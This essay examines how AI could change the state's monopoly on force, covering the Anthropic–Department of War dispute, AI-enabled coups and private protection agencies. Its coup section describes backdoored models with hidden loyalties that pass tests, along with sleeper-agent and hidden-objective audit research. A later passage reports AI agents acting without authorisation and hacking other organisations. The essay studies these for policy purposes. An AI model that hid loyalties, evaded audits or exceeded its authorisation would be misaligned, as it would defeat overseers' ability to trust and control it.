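Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes an extreme version of an unchallengeable monopoly for colonies around other stars. Nobody has suggested it for today's countries. Police on Earth can deter crime by punishing it afterwards, but if colonists in one galaxy attacked another, people in neighbouring galaxies might not find out for millions of years, too late for punishment to deter anyone.

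Forethought, a research group, therefore suggests that every probe leaving the solar system should carry a superintelligent AI that enforces a short universal code. The code would forbid colonists from seizing others' resources, destroying the universe (if physics allows it), or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. The AI would monitor heavy industry and the construction of other AI systems so that no one could overpower it. It would stop any new probe that didn't carry a copy of the AI, and would otherwise leave the colonists to govern themselves.

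The name comes from Nozick's minimal state. His protection agency had to win its clients, but this one would arrive before its clients did. It would also separate the parts of the monopoly in an unusual way. The machine would have all the capacity for force, and its code would determine what force was licensed. Command would belong to whoever could lawfully amend the code, perhaps by a vote across many stars, and no local ruler could seize it.

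Forethought lists serious drawbacks. A code too broad or too hard to change could end moral progress, and one too easy to change might not stop anybody. If every nightwatchman were identical, a single bug would affect them all. Different designs would reduce that risk, but each extra design increases the chance that at least one is flawed, and one failure might destroy everyone. The group would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the AI could enforce only the narrow code. It also says that nobody should trust any current government with this power, because tools for finding terrorists can also find dissidents.

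### Two ways out of the corridor

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty needs a strong state and a society strong enough to control it.

In a hypothetical town, gangs rob the shops and the police are too few to stop them. The council gives the police chief cameras on every street, and the robberies stop. If the council can also read the camera logs and dismiss the chief, the residents are safer from the gangs and still have some protection from him. If it can't, he can use the cameras against councillors who annoy him. If the gangs gain access to the cameras first, the police are worse off than before.

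Acemoglu and Robinson call the state Leviathan, after Hobbes. A despotic Leviathan dominates society, and an absent one can't keep order. Liberty exists in the corridor between the two. In an interview with Nick Spencer for the magazine *Prospect*, Robinson put China on the despotic side and Yemen and Lebanon on the absent side. He said that Poland moved into the corridor when Soviet power collapsed because its state was less powerful than Russia's and it had a well-organised opposition in the Solidarity movement. Russia remained too far from it.

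People without a state aren't free either. They may avoid violence by following strict customs, which Acemoglu and Robinson call the "cage of norms", according to MIT News. A country stays in the corridor only if state and society keep growing stronger together. Acemoglu and Robinson name this race after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's story, who runs as fast as she can and stays where she is.

Bullock and colleagues think AI as capable as skilled people could leave a government with either too much power or too little. A government that adopts it faster than everyone else can use it to monitor people cheaply and to replace officials who might have objected. If private groups adopt it faster, the government may lose the ability to enforce its rules, and with it much of its legitimacy. They recommend human oversight of automated decisions and technology that protects privacy.

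The corridor describes these dangers better than it predicts which will happen. It has no measurements, so almost any outcome would fit it afterwards. But it explains how the same technology could strengthen the monopoly in one country and weaken it in another, depending on who adopts it first and whether anyone can check how they use it.

### How a stronger monopoly could still fail

A central system gives a state's enemies one place to attack. In 2015 the American government disclosed that hackers had stolen records on more than 21 million people from the agency that handles its background checks. Records on every citizen would be worth far more to a foreign power. Central systems can also fail without being attacked. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers around the world and grounded thousands of flights. A similar fault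 in a robot police force could leave a country without police until it was fixed.

Adding copies doesn't solve this, because the calculation for stored data holds only if the copies fail independently. Finnveden and his co-authors say that cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about how much control a dominant institution would need. A state could buy from several suppliers and keep some human police, but it would then save less and be less certain of obedience.

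Rulers can also have all the force they need and still not know what is happening. In 1958, Chinese officials who were afraid to disappoint Mao reported a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, when the true figure was about 200 million. The state took grain on the basis of such reports, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. Satellites and AI could now measure a harvest without relying on officials, which would help rulers detect this kind of lie.

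Surveillance would be less useful for learning what people think. Bostrom expects that people who know they are always on record will become guarded and conventional, which would make the recordings less revealing. Whoever maintains the system can also change what the ruler sees. Developers have found that AI models often learn to tell users what they want to hear, and a frightened dictator is likely to encourage this.

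States are also often slow to use what they buy. Bullock and colleagues cite a field trial in which a tax department received a program for detecting fake companies. Inspectors confirmed that the firms it flagged didn't exist, but the department acted late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for following up.

This objection is about timing, so it could matter a great deal at first but much less later. Open-weight models are about a year or less behind the best closed ones, so an armed group could be using a new capability while a ministry is still writing the contract for it. Governments can move quickly under pressure. Ukraine built a large drone industry within about two years. But Ukraine had been invaded, and a government at peace may not start until after the first serious attack.

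## The view that the monopoly will survive but change hands

A state's soldiers and police, or the machines that replace them, could remain the only lawful force in its territory while someone other than the government decides what they do. People who expect this usually think control would pass either to the companies that supply the machines or to a small group, inside a government or an AI company, that might arrange for the machines to obey nobody else.

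The worry about companies turned into a lawsuit in 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the American military use its AI for two purposes.

### Two exceptions in a contract

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California includes emails, memos and public posts from both sides, who dispute few of the facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its public one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

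These limits were a written policy that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce once it had delivered a model. It also couldn't see what the military asked the model. The limits were already in place in July 2025, when the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides began discussing a new deployment, and the Department asked for a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, Amodei explained that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He objected to surveillance because he thought AI made possible things that existing law didn't anticipate, so "lawful" was too weak a limit.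 He also offered several times to help the Department move to another supplier.

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic still refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and shut it out of military work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to serve national defence, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. The two plans were inconsistent, because labelling Anthropic a risk implied that it threatened national security, while using the Act implied that it was essential to national security.

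Amodei (2026) replied on 26 February, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, that he believed deeply in using AI to defend the United States. He accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted.

About an hour before the deadline, President Trump used social media to tell every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Department of War and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then accused the company of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and announced that no business that worked with the military could have any commercial dealings with it. Under that ban, Anthropic could have lost suppliers and customers with no connection to defence.

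The formal documents came later and were narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said that the letter he received on 4 March plainly applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of the Department's contracts. Michael had called Anthropic an unacceptable national security threat in a memo on 2 March. On the morning of 4 March, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

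### Two courts and two laws

The Department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The law in that case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. By the time of the ruling, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

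National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW* adds that the government conceded it had no legal basis for Hegseth's ban on unrelated business. The ruling left the Department free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind that designation covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude's design when it trained the model to refuse certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but they wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge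 Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now exclude any contractor that enforced, lawfully and in good faith, a restriction officials disliked.

The two courts also drew different conclusions from similar evidence. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists two facts that persuaded the Washington judges: Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms. In her order, Judge Lin noted a refusal at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the public version of Claude, and wrote that Anthropic worked promptly to fix it. She also described an unnamed executive who questioned Claude's use in an operation, possibly the one that the Washington judges considered. Amodei told the Department before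 the ban that the company did not object to that use.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, complaining that the Pentagon reached its "conclusion first and justification later" (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

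The request was still pending in late November. Until the court decides otherwise, the Department can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it on Department work, but the September ruling doesn't bar other agencies from using it. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but it has survived comfortably. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that it raised $81.3 billion on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November, the most any company had raised in a listing.

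### Can a state tolerate such a company?

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thinks the law matters less than who holds power. In the passages that Noahpinion quotes, he argues that decisions about American military force belong to an elected president and Congress, and that nobody elected Amodei. Drawing on Amodei's own comparison of AI with nuclear weapons, he argues that if a private company had invented nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the government would have had every incentive to destroy it. He concludes that if Anthropic does not accept a subordinate position, the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei. Thompson grants that today's models are nowhere near rivalling the American military, and he bases his argument on the capabilities Amodei expects future models to have.

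Noah Smith agrees, although he is a friend of Amodei and dislikes the administration's methods. He observes that Americans may own guns but not a tank with a working main gun or a nuclear bomb. He argues that if one company alone controlled a superintelligent AI, its chief executive would in effect be "the Emperor of Earth", and that if several companies had one each, their heads would be warlords. Smith thinks no state would let either happen, and he advises the companies to submit.

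Alex Karp runs Palantir, a data company that sells heavily to the military. He argues that if technology companies take white-collar workers' jobs and also let down the armed forces, the public will want to nationalise them.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the Trump White House in 2025, concedes much of this. He says it doesn't sound right for private companies to limit what the military does, and he thinks the military probably shouldn't sign such terms. But both the Biden and Trump administrations signed them. Ball says the rational answer to a bad contract was to cancel it and explain why. Instead, the government threatened the company's existence, telling every business in the country to deal on its terms or be ruined. To Ball, this means private property no longer exists where national security is concerned. One of Smith's readers pointed out that a Democratic president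 could later do the same to SpaceX or Palantir.

Ball can be right that the penalty was wrong even if Smith's prediction is correct. Excluding Anthropic did nothing to solve Smith's problem, because the company still has its models, its computers and the people who know how to train the next version. Amodei's signature wouldn't have solved it either, because a company that lets the army use its AI for every lawful purpose still possesses the AI. A government that took the nuclear comparison seriously would have to control the systems themselves. In 1946 Congress made the federal government the only lawful owner of the material for atomic bombs, and private companies couldn't own any until 1964.

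Thompson's appeal to elections also applies only to democracies, while Smith expects dictatorships to seize frontier AI too. Smith's prediction may be right, but it doesn't justify the seizures. If a government took over the country's most powerful AI, citizens would have to ask who inside the government controlled it, and an election every four years might not protect them much.

### War as a service

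Anthropic's case concerned one supplier among several, but Barrett-Taylor and Ford, in *Eroding Sovereignty in the Age of "War as a Service"*, think states have already given up more control than that case suggests. States have always bought weapons from private firms, but a ministry that bought a ship owned it. Armed forces now rent much of what they fight with, including cloud computing, data analysis and AI models, and the companies that own these systems can change or withdraw them. Barrett-Taylor and Ford call this "war as a service", after software sold to businesses by subscription.

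A single targeting decision may rely on a cable, a data centre, a cloud account and an algorithm, each with a different owner and perhaps in a different country. A single expired licence or server failure could stop the system. If the algorithm picks the wrong target, it isn't clear whether to blame the state that acted on the result, the contractor that supplied the algorithm or the company that hosted it. The engineers who keep the system running do some of the work of munitions makers, but international law treats them as civilians.

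An essay in the magazine Palladium gives dollar figures for this dependence. Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding targets with AI, began as a $70 million contract, of which Google was to get $9 million. It is now worth $1.5 billion, and Palantir does nearly $800 million of the work. The essay argues that such software is hard to change without the people who wrote it, which gives them influence over how it develops. During the 2026 war with Iran, SpaceX and the Pentagon argued about which subscription tier the military needed to control its drones, and the cost of each drone doubled.

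Ukraine's forces have relied on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, since the first weeks of the Russian invasion in 2022, and the company's decisions have affected their operations. That September, Ukraine sent sea drones full of explosives towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol and asked Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, to switch on coverage near Crimea. He refused, and later said that agreeing would have made his company complicit in a major act of war. The drones lost contact and drifted ashore. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had also ordered engineers to cut coverage over parts of the Kherson region during a Ukrainian advance in September 2022, though SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In February 2026 SpaceX helped Ukraine by disconnecting terminals there that the Ukrainian government hadn't approved, including smuggled ones that Russian units had been using.

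### Whether a refusal amounts to holding force

SpaceX had no weapons in any of these episodes, and Musk couldn't have sent the sea drones anywhere himself. But he determined whether a particular attack could happen that night, which is the kind of decision commanders make. In terms of capacity, licence and command, a supplier that refuses takes away some of the state's capacity. If it can refuse in the middle of an operation, it has something close to a share of command.

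Michael accused Anthropic of wanting that. He testified that in December 2025 its leaders told him the Department would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the limits. An officer who has to phone a company before firing isn't fully in command. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operations. The call would also have relaxed a limit that otherwise had no exceptions. Still, a rule both sides agree on in advance intrudes much less than a company official deciding case by case.

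How much a refusal matters depends largely on how quickly the customer can find a replacement.

| Supplier | What it refused | What the customer did |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | To renew its work on Maven | Gave the work to others, notably Palantir |
| SpaceX, 2022 | Starlink coverage near Crimea | Lost the attack |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Some cloud and AI services for an Israeli military unit | Reportedly moved its data elsewhere |
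| Anthropic, 2026 | Two uses of Claude | Turned to rivals and ordered Claude's removal within 180 days |

The table suggests that a state can often replace a platform provider, given some months and a few competitors, although Barrett-Taylor and Ford say it can't simply dismiss one as it could a mercenary. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. But a replacement may be less capable. In April, a month after Hegseth called Anthropic a risk to national security, White House officials were discussing with the company how the government might use Mythos, a newer model with strong cyber capabilities. They would have had little reason for those talks if a rival's product had been just as good.

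A state's power over its suppliers also depends on its own laws. The United States could have tried to compel Anthropic, and the D.C. Circuit's reading gives it a great deal of power over other suppliers. A National Law Review article raises the concern that this reading could even cover a software company that is merely able to cut off customers who don't pay. Ukraine had no such power over SpaceX. Most governments are closer to Ukraine's position, since they buy these services from a few American or Chinese firms.

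States depended on suppliers in this way before cloud computing. The American government also used a supplier's veto when it stopped Ukraine from firing long-range American missiles deep into Russia until November 2024. But a state can appeal to an ally's officials and invoke treaties, whereas in 2022 Ukraine had to persuade one businessman overnight.

A company holds force in the full sense only when it has people or machines that will act on its orders. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, had tens of thousands of armed men. When the defence ministry tried to bring them under its own contracts in June 2023, their leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, took over a military headquarters in Rostov and sent a column to within a few hundred kilometres of Moscow. A company could not do this by refusing to renew a subscription. Companies that fly armed drones for a government, as contractors have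 in Haiti, resemble Wagner more than Anthropic.

An AI company could move towards Wagner's position without hiring soldiers if it could change what a weapon's software did after the army had received it. According to undisputed evidence in the California case, Anthropic couldn't do this. A delivered model stays as it is until someone replaces it, and the military and its cloud providers test each replacement before using it. A drone fleet that took its instructions from a company's servers, or installed the company's updates overnight without testing them, would be far more exposed to such changes. So how the software is installed may matter more to the monopoly than who supplies it. A ministry that runs its own copy of an open-weight model avoids the problem almost completely, although it may have to accept a weaker model.

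### Coups that need few plotters

A government with full control of its suppliers could still lose command to some of its own members. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power using AI systems in place of the many human supporters that earlier plotters needed. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in a 2025 Forethought report that sufficiently advanced AI could make such a coup possible even in an established democracy.

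The risk that a recruit will talk grows quickly with the size of a plot. Suppose each person who learns of a plot has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that somebody reports it is

$$1-(0.98)^n$$

where *n* is the number of people who know. With a hundred people in the secret, it is 87%. With five, it is about 10%. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why it would matter so much if machines did the work of the other ninety-five.

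Forethought's report describes three ways AI could make this possible. In the simplest, a head of state or a general replaces human staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. He might present the change as modernisation or a way to stop leaks. Each purchase could look reasonable, and the law might not specify whom the machines should obey if their commander broke it. If he then told them to close the parliament, no officer would be in a position to object.

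The loyalty might also be hidden. Someone at an AI company, perhaps its chief executive, could train a model to behave normally in every test but to serve him at a certain moment. If the army then used that model in its robots, it would unknowingly deploy a force loyal to him. Every copy of the model would have the same loyalty, so the threat would be larger than that of a single human spy. If the company used the model to help build its successors, they might inherit the loyalty too.

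Finally, a few people could have the best systems to themselves. AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, and release some only to chosen customers. For a short time, the leaders of a company or a government project might be the only people with AI that far surpassed human experts at hacking, designing weapons, planning and persuading. They could use it to gain influence until they were strong enough to seize power. Open-weight models now trail the best models by a few months, which isn't long to plan a coup. But a lead of a few months would be a much bigger advantage if AI were doing AI research and improving quickly as a result.

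The three routes need different technology. Openly loyal machвines can't replace human enforcers until they can do the same work, which today's robots can't. A hidden loyalty requires the army to adopt the plotter's model widely without noticing the loyalty. Exclusive access to advanced AI could become dangerous first, because hacking and planning need no robots. It is also the least certain to end in a coup, since the plotters would eventually need people or machines to enforce their orders.

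In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model for safety reasons. It announced that it would deploy the model for defensive cybersecurity work, and it gave access to selected partners, including parts of the government. That may well have been wise, because criminals could misuse such a model. But the more dangerous an AI is in anyone's hands, the stronger the safety argument for giving it to only a few people, who then have an advantage over everyone else.

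### When the army and the police are machines

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, has argued in interviews that coups become harder to prevent once AI systems staff the army and the police. Today a would-be dictator needs officers and soldiers to cooperate. If AI systems do their jobs, how people designed and trained those systems determines whether they cooperate, and no separate armed body remains to stop them if the design is bad.

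Research on past coups helps explain what would be lost if robots replaced soldiers. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana, found that most officers try to avoid fighting other soldiers and join the side they expect to win. Plotters therefore hurry to the broadcasting station to convince officers that the coup will succeed, but their opponents can also try to convince them that it will fail. When Spanish officers held the parliament at gunpoint in February 1981, King Juan Carlos telephoned the regional commanders and then went on television to order them to support the constitution. Most of those who had been hesitating stayed in their barracks, and the coup collapsed the next day.

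Machines that already obeyed a coup plotter wouldn't hesitate, and nobody could persuade them to change sides. The coup could be over before its opponents had time to organize. Nervous governments now ask how their troops feel, but questioning the machines would reveal little if they had been trained to hide their loyalty to the plotter during tests.

Armies will probably automate gradually, which makes the danger easy to miss. If some of an army's machines follow a plotter, human soldiers can still defeat them when machines provide a third of the army's strength, but probably not when they provide nine tenths. No single purchase of robots would mark the point at which the soldiers lost that ability. A legislature therefore has to check whom or what the machines will obey while people still hold most of the weapons. It could refuse to fund the next order until it found out, but refusing would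 have little effect after a takeover.

### Safeguards and their weak points

Forethought's report recommends that AI systems refuse to help with coups, and that AI systems used by the army and police obey the law rather than whoever gives the orders. This would restore some of the protection that human soldiers and police have provided when they refused to fire on crowds. In principle, it is compatible with the contract clause Hegseth wanted, because a system that rejected illegal orders would still be available for "all lawful uses".

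Coup plotters usually claim to be acting legally, though, by declaring an emergency or disputing an election result. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, the Constitutional Court took four months to rule that he had violated the constitution. A robot outside the parliament would have had to decide that night whether to obey. If it refused orders too readily, an enemy could disable it in wartime with a forged legal objection, but if it deferred to the president's lawyers, the safeguard would offer little protection. One answer is a short list of acts that robots must refuse whatever their orders, such as stopping legislators from meeting. This would catch crude coups but miss subtler ones that avoid the listed acts.

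American suppliers have a more immediate problem, because under the D.C. Circuit's ruling a company that trains its model to refuse tasks the Department considers lawful may count as having manipulated the model. The former officials who support Anthropic say no company can promise safe products if every safeguard the Pentagon dislikes "invites a supply-chain risk designation". A legislature could solve this by requiring the refusals by law, so that neither a company nor a general could be accused of inventing them.

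Forethought's report recommends audits to find hidden loyalties. Experiments suggest that audits can work, but only if the auditors have nearly full access to the model and its training data. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. The next year Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, didn't.

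A real plotter would try harder than those researchers to leave no trace, and an audit that finds no hidden loyalty doesn't prove that the model has none. Auditors also have to know that the robots run the model they examined, and anyone who can alter it afterwards can invalidate the audit. They will probably need AI to help search such a large system, and if that AI comes from the same company as the model, it may have the same loyalty.

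The remaining proposal is to avoid relying on any one company or official. A government would buy AI for its critical systems from several independent suppliers, and AI companies would share their best systems with several parties, such as different branches of government and outside evaluators. A plotter would then have to corrupt several systems, and a legislature with AI as good as the president's would be more likely to notice what he was doing.

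Using robots from several companies costs more, and the systems may be less independent than they look. Few companies can build the best models, and they hire from the same small group of researchers and often train on overlapping data. Even if different companies' robots guarded different buildings, one corrupted fleet might be enough to take the capital. Dictators have long kept rival forces to guard against coups, and their armies have often fought worse because the forces don't trust each other. Sharing the best systems widely also gives more people the chance to misuse or steal them.

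Having many suppliers also makes it easier for a government to ignore any one that objects. Hegseth told Amodei that the Department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, and within days it showed that it could use them. This keeps any one company from dictating terms to the state. But a president who wanted an AI to help him stay in power illegally could also keep asking suppliers until one agreed. He would be stopped only if every capable supplier refused, and they compete for his contracts. A legal limit that binds every supplier would be more reliable, provided the courts could still enforce it against the president.

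### AI systems as an armed party

Smith's prediction that AI companies would produce emperors or warlords assumed that superintelligent AI would stay under human control. If it didn't, AI systems could themselves hold force, with capacity and command but no licence from anyone. Smith suspects that this was one of Anthropic's main fears in the dispute, because military work might teach an AI values that led it to treat people as a threat. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their AI agents had acted without authorisation, in some cases by breaking into other organisations' computers. Holding territory would require much more, including electricity, spare parts and weapons that people now control, but a government that automated its army and arms factories would remove much of that obstacle. Audits for hidden loyalties would also offer some protection, since an auditor who looks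 for secret obedience to a person may also find a goal that nobody put there on purpose. Buying from several suppliers would help less if the systems could communicate and found that they shared a goal.

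## The view that force should not be held by one party

Safeguards against a machine-run coup are meant to keep whoever commands the state's force within the law. David Friedman, an American economist and anarchist, would prefer that nobody had that command. He defines a government as "an agency of legitimized coercion", meaning that most people accept acts from it that they would call robbery or kidnapping if anyone else did them. His book *The Machinery of Freedom* (1973) proposes that private firms sell protection instead, with no rights that their customers lack. A firm that arrested the wrong man would owe him damages, as any private person would.

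Friedman's main example is a stolen television. The owner calls his protection agency, Tannahelp, whose camera has filmed Joe Bock carrying the set away. Bock denies it. When Tannahelp threatens to send six men to his door, he answers that his own agency, Dawn Defense, will protect him. If Dawn sent eight men, there would be a fight, and both firms might then have to pay their staff more for the risk and raise their prices. A third firm would then take their customers. So the two agencies hire an arbitrator. If the arbitrator finds Bock guilty, Dawn stops protecting him, and if he finds Bock innocent, Tannahelp pays for the trouble it caused. Friedman expects each pair of agencies to agree in advance on an arbitrator, and therefore on the law that applies between their customers.

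If the television is worth $500 and a fight would cost each firm $2,000, Tannahelp would lose money by fighting even if it were certain to win. *Anarchy and Efficient Law* (Friedman 1996) cites lawsuits as evidence that companies behave this way. In one American study, fewer than 10% of malpractice claims went to trial, and in another, fewer than 1% of road-injury claimants reached a verdict. But these companies were avoiding a trial whose result the state would have enforced, so the figures are weaker evidence about firms whose alternative to settling is violence.

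His other evidence is closer to anarchy. Ranchers in Shasta County, California, deal with stray cattle by local custom and ignore the law. If an owner keeps letting his animals wander, his neighbours gossip about him, and if that fails they may drive the animals a long way off. But these people live beside each other for years and know whose cow it is, so gossip threatens them much more than it would the sender of an unmarked drone.

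Friedman's argument also depends on fighting being expensive, and robots would make it cheaper. Suppose a fight cost Tannahelp only $100 in broken machines, and it expected to win nine times out of ten. Fighting would then bring in $350 on average, compared with $250 from going to an arbitrator equally likely to rule either way. The firms could still do better by negotiating, but Tannahelp would hold out for terms that reflected its strength. Friedman accepts that the original bargain between agencies rests on threats. If such a system had begun in the American South in the 1840s, he writes, slaves might have bargained their way to freedom, but on very bad terms. He expects the original terms to last because reopening them is dangerous for everyone, but it would be less dangerous if fighting damaged only machines.

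### A network that could become a government

Nozick thought one protection agency would come to dominate each area. Friedman answers that customers would leave any agency that kept fighting, because they would not want battles near their homes. He guesses that the United States would have closer to 10,000 agencies than to three, which at today's population would mean an average of about 34,000 customers each. If a few agencies began to act like a government, their customers could hire others to protect them.

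In *Law as a Public Good* (1992), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that protection agencies could become a government without any of them conquering the rest. Cartels usually fail because a member cheats or a newcomer offers a lower price. But while a supermarket can serve its customers without its rivals' cooperation, a protection agency can do little for its customers without a fight if other agencies ignore its decisions. An agency outside the network of those that respect each other's decisions therefore has almost nothing to sell. The members could agree to shut out any agency that undercut them, divide the country into territories, and start collecting taxes. The exchange continued with Friedman's *Law as a Private Good* (1994) and Cowen's *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy*.

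Friedman needs the agencies to be able to act together against outlaws, but Cowen argues that this ability would also let them act against competitors. If there are too many agencies to organise a cartel, there are also too many to organise the punishment of outlaws. "We cannot have it both ways," he writes. He also doubts that the number of agencies matters much, since the United States already has about 18,000 police forces and they don't compete for customers. In his view, the number of independent bodies that can give a final ruling is what counts.

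The best answer to Cowen is Caplan's (1993) *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"*, which distinguishes two kinds of boycott. Agencies protect themselves by refusing to deal with thieves, so nobody has to make them do it. But an agency that refuses to deal with an honest price-cutter gives up profitable business for the good of the whole industry, and will be tempted to break the boycott. Agencies could therefore sustain a boycott of outlaws even if they couldn't sustain a cartel.

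Caplan concedes that a strong enough network could enforce the second kind too. Visa could, because a bank it expelled would have trouble issuing any cards. He expects protection to be a weak network, mainly because most crime is local. Twenty agencies in Los Angeles would deal with each other constantly but hardly ever with agencies in Boston, and any of them could still guard buildings if the others cut it off. The weakness of the network therefore depends on where criminals are. When a thief in one country can empty accounts in fifty others, or send a drone from a passing lorry, an agency needs working relations with agencies nearly everywhere, and expulsion becomes a much more serious threat.

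Medieval Iceland gives some support to both sides. From 930 it had courts and a law code but no king or police, and a farmer could choose which chieftain to follow. The arrangement lasted more than three hundred years. By the early thirteenth century, however, a handful of families had gained control of most chieftaincies. They fought each other for decades, and in the 1260s the Icelanders accepted the rule of the Norwegian king.

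Friedman also relies on a restraint that robots don't have. Asked why protection agencies wouldn't seize power, he replies that armies could do so today and are stopped mostly by the attitudes of the men with guns. He thinks managers chosen for pleasing customers would be safer than politicians and generals. Cowen sees little difference in temperament between the two groups, and adds that businessmen could keep the profits of a coup. If robots replaced the human guards, the managers' scruples would be the only restraint of this kind left.

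Hanson (2000), in *Law as a Regulated Private Good*, finds merit in all three men's arguments but thinks even a small chance of such a cartel is enough to deter most people. He proposes private police, courts and law under a central power limited to breaking up cartels and defending the country. This is probably the most workable version of Friedman's idea, but it restores much of the monopoly, since the central power would have to be stronger than any likely alliance of agencies. Hanson relies on public opinion to keep the central power to those two jobs.

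### Protection that needs no guardian

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, hopes that better technology can reduce the need for a protector of any kind. His *My techno-optimism* (2023) introduced "d/acc", short for defensive, decentralised or differential acceleration. He wants people to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, especially those that work without a central authority. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes his complaint that too many plans to save the world give a few people "extreme and opaque power". One of his historical examples is Switzerland, whose mountains made it easier to defend and may have helped it keep a decentralised government.

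Protection against airborne disease is one of the fields he favours. Air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps make a room safer without monitoring the people in it, whereas Bostrom's remedy for a man-made plague was to watch everyone closely enough to catch whoever was making it.

If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, and cleaning a building's air prevents 80% of the infections there, then cleaning the air in every building would cut new infections to 0.6 per case and the outbreak would die out. If the equipment covered only the places where half the infections happen, each case would still lead to 1.8 new ones and the outbreak would grow. To stop that growth, it would have to cover the places where about five sixths of infections happen. But a landlord who pays for the equipment gets only part of the benefit, because much of it goes to people his tenants would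 have infected elsewhere. Friedman admits a similar problem in his market for law, where two agencies bargaining over pollution would ignore the neighbours who breathe the same air. Clean air would therefore probably need a building code or a subsidy, which still requires a government, but that government wouldn't need to watch its citizens.

Cryptography fits Buterin's idea better. A person can give five friends one secret key each and require any three of the keys to move her savings. A thief would then need three keys, and no bank or official could take the money alone. Buterin points out that most cryptocurrency has not been stolen in over a decade, although anyone in the world can try to take it. Unlike an air filter, encryption protects its user fully even if her neighbours don't use it.

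Cryptography can protect a person's money, but it doesn't protect her body. In January 2025, kidnappers in France seized David Balland, a co-founder of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptographic keys. They cut off one of his fingers and demanded a ransom in cryptocurrency. An elite unit of the French gendarmerie freed him. Strong security for the money had given criminals a reason to attack a person instead, and he still needed an armed force to rescue him.

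Buterin, too, would combine defence with other measures. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc: one year later"* (2025) reports that he proposed legal liability for AI's developers and users, and a worldwide "soft pause" that could cut available computing power by 90–99%. Chips would need regular signatures from several international bodies, and the signatures would allow either every chip to run or none, so that nobody could favour their own side. This cleverly limits the power of whoever controls the pause, but a system that can restrict computing worldwide is still highly centralised. Buterin evidently thinks local defences might not be ready in time.

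### Armies and missiles

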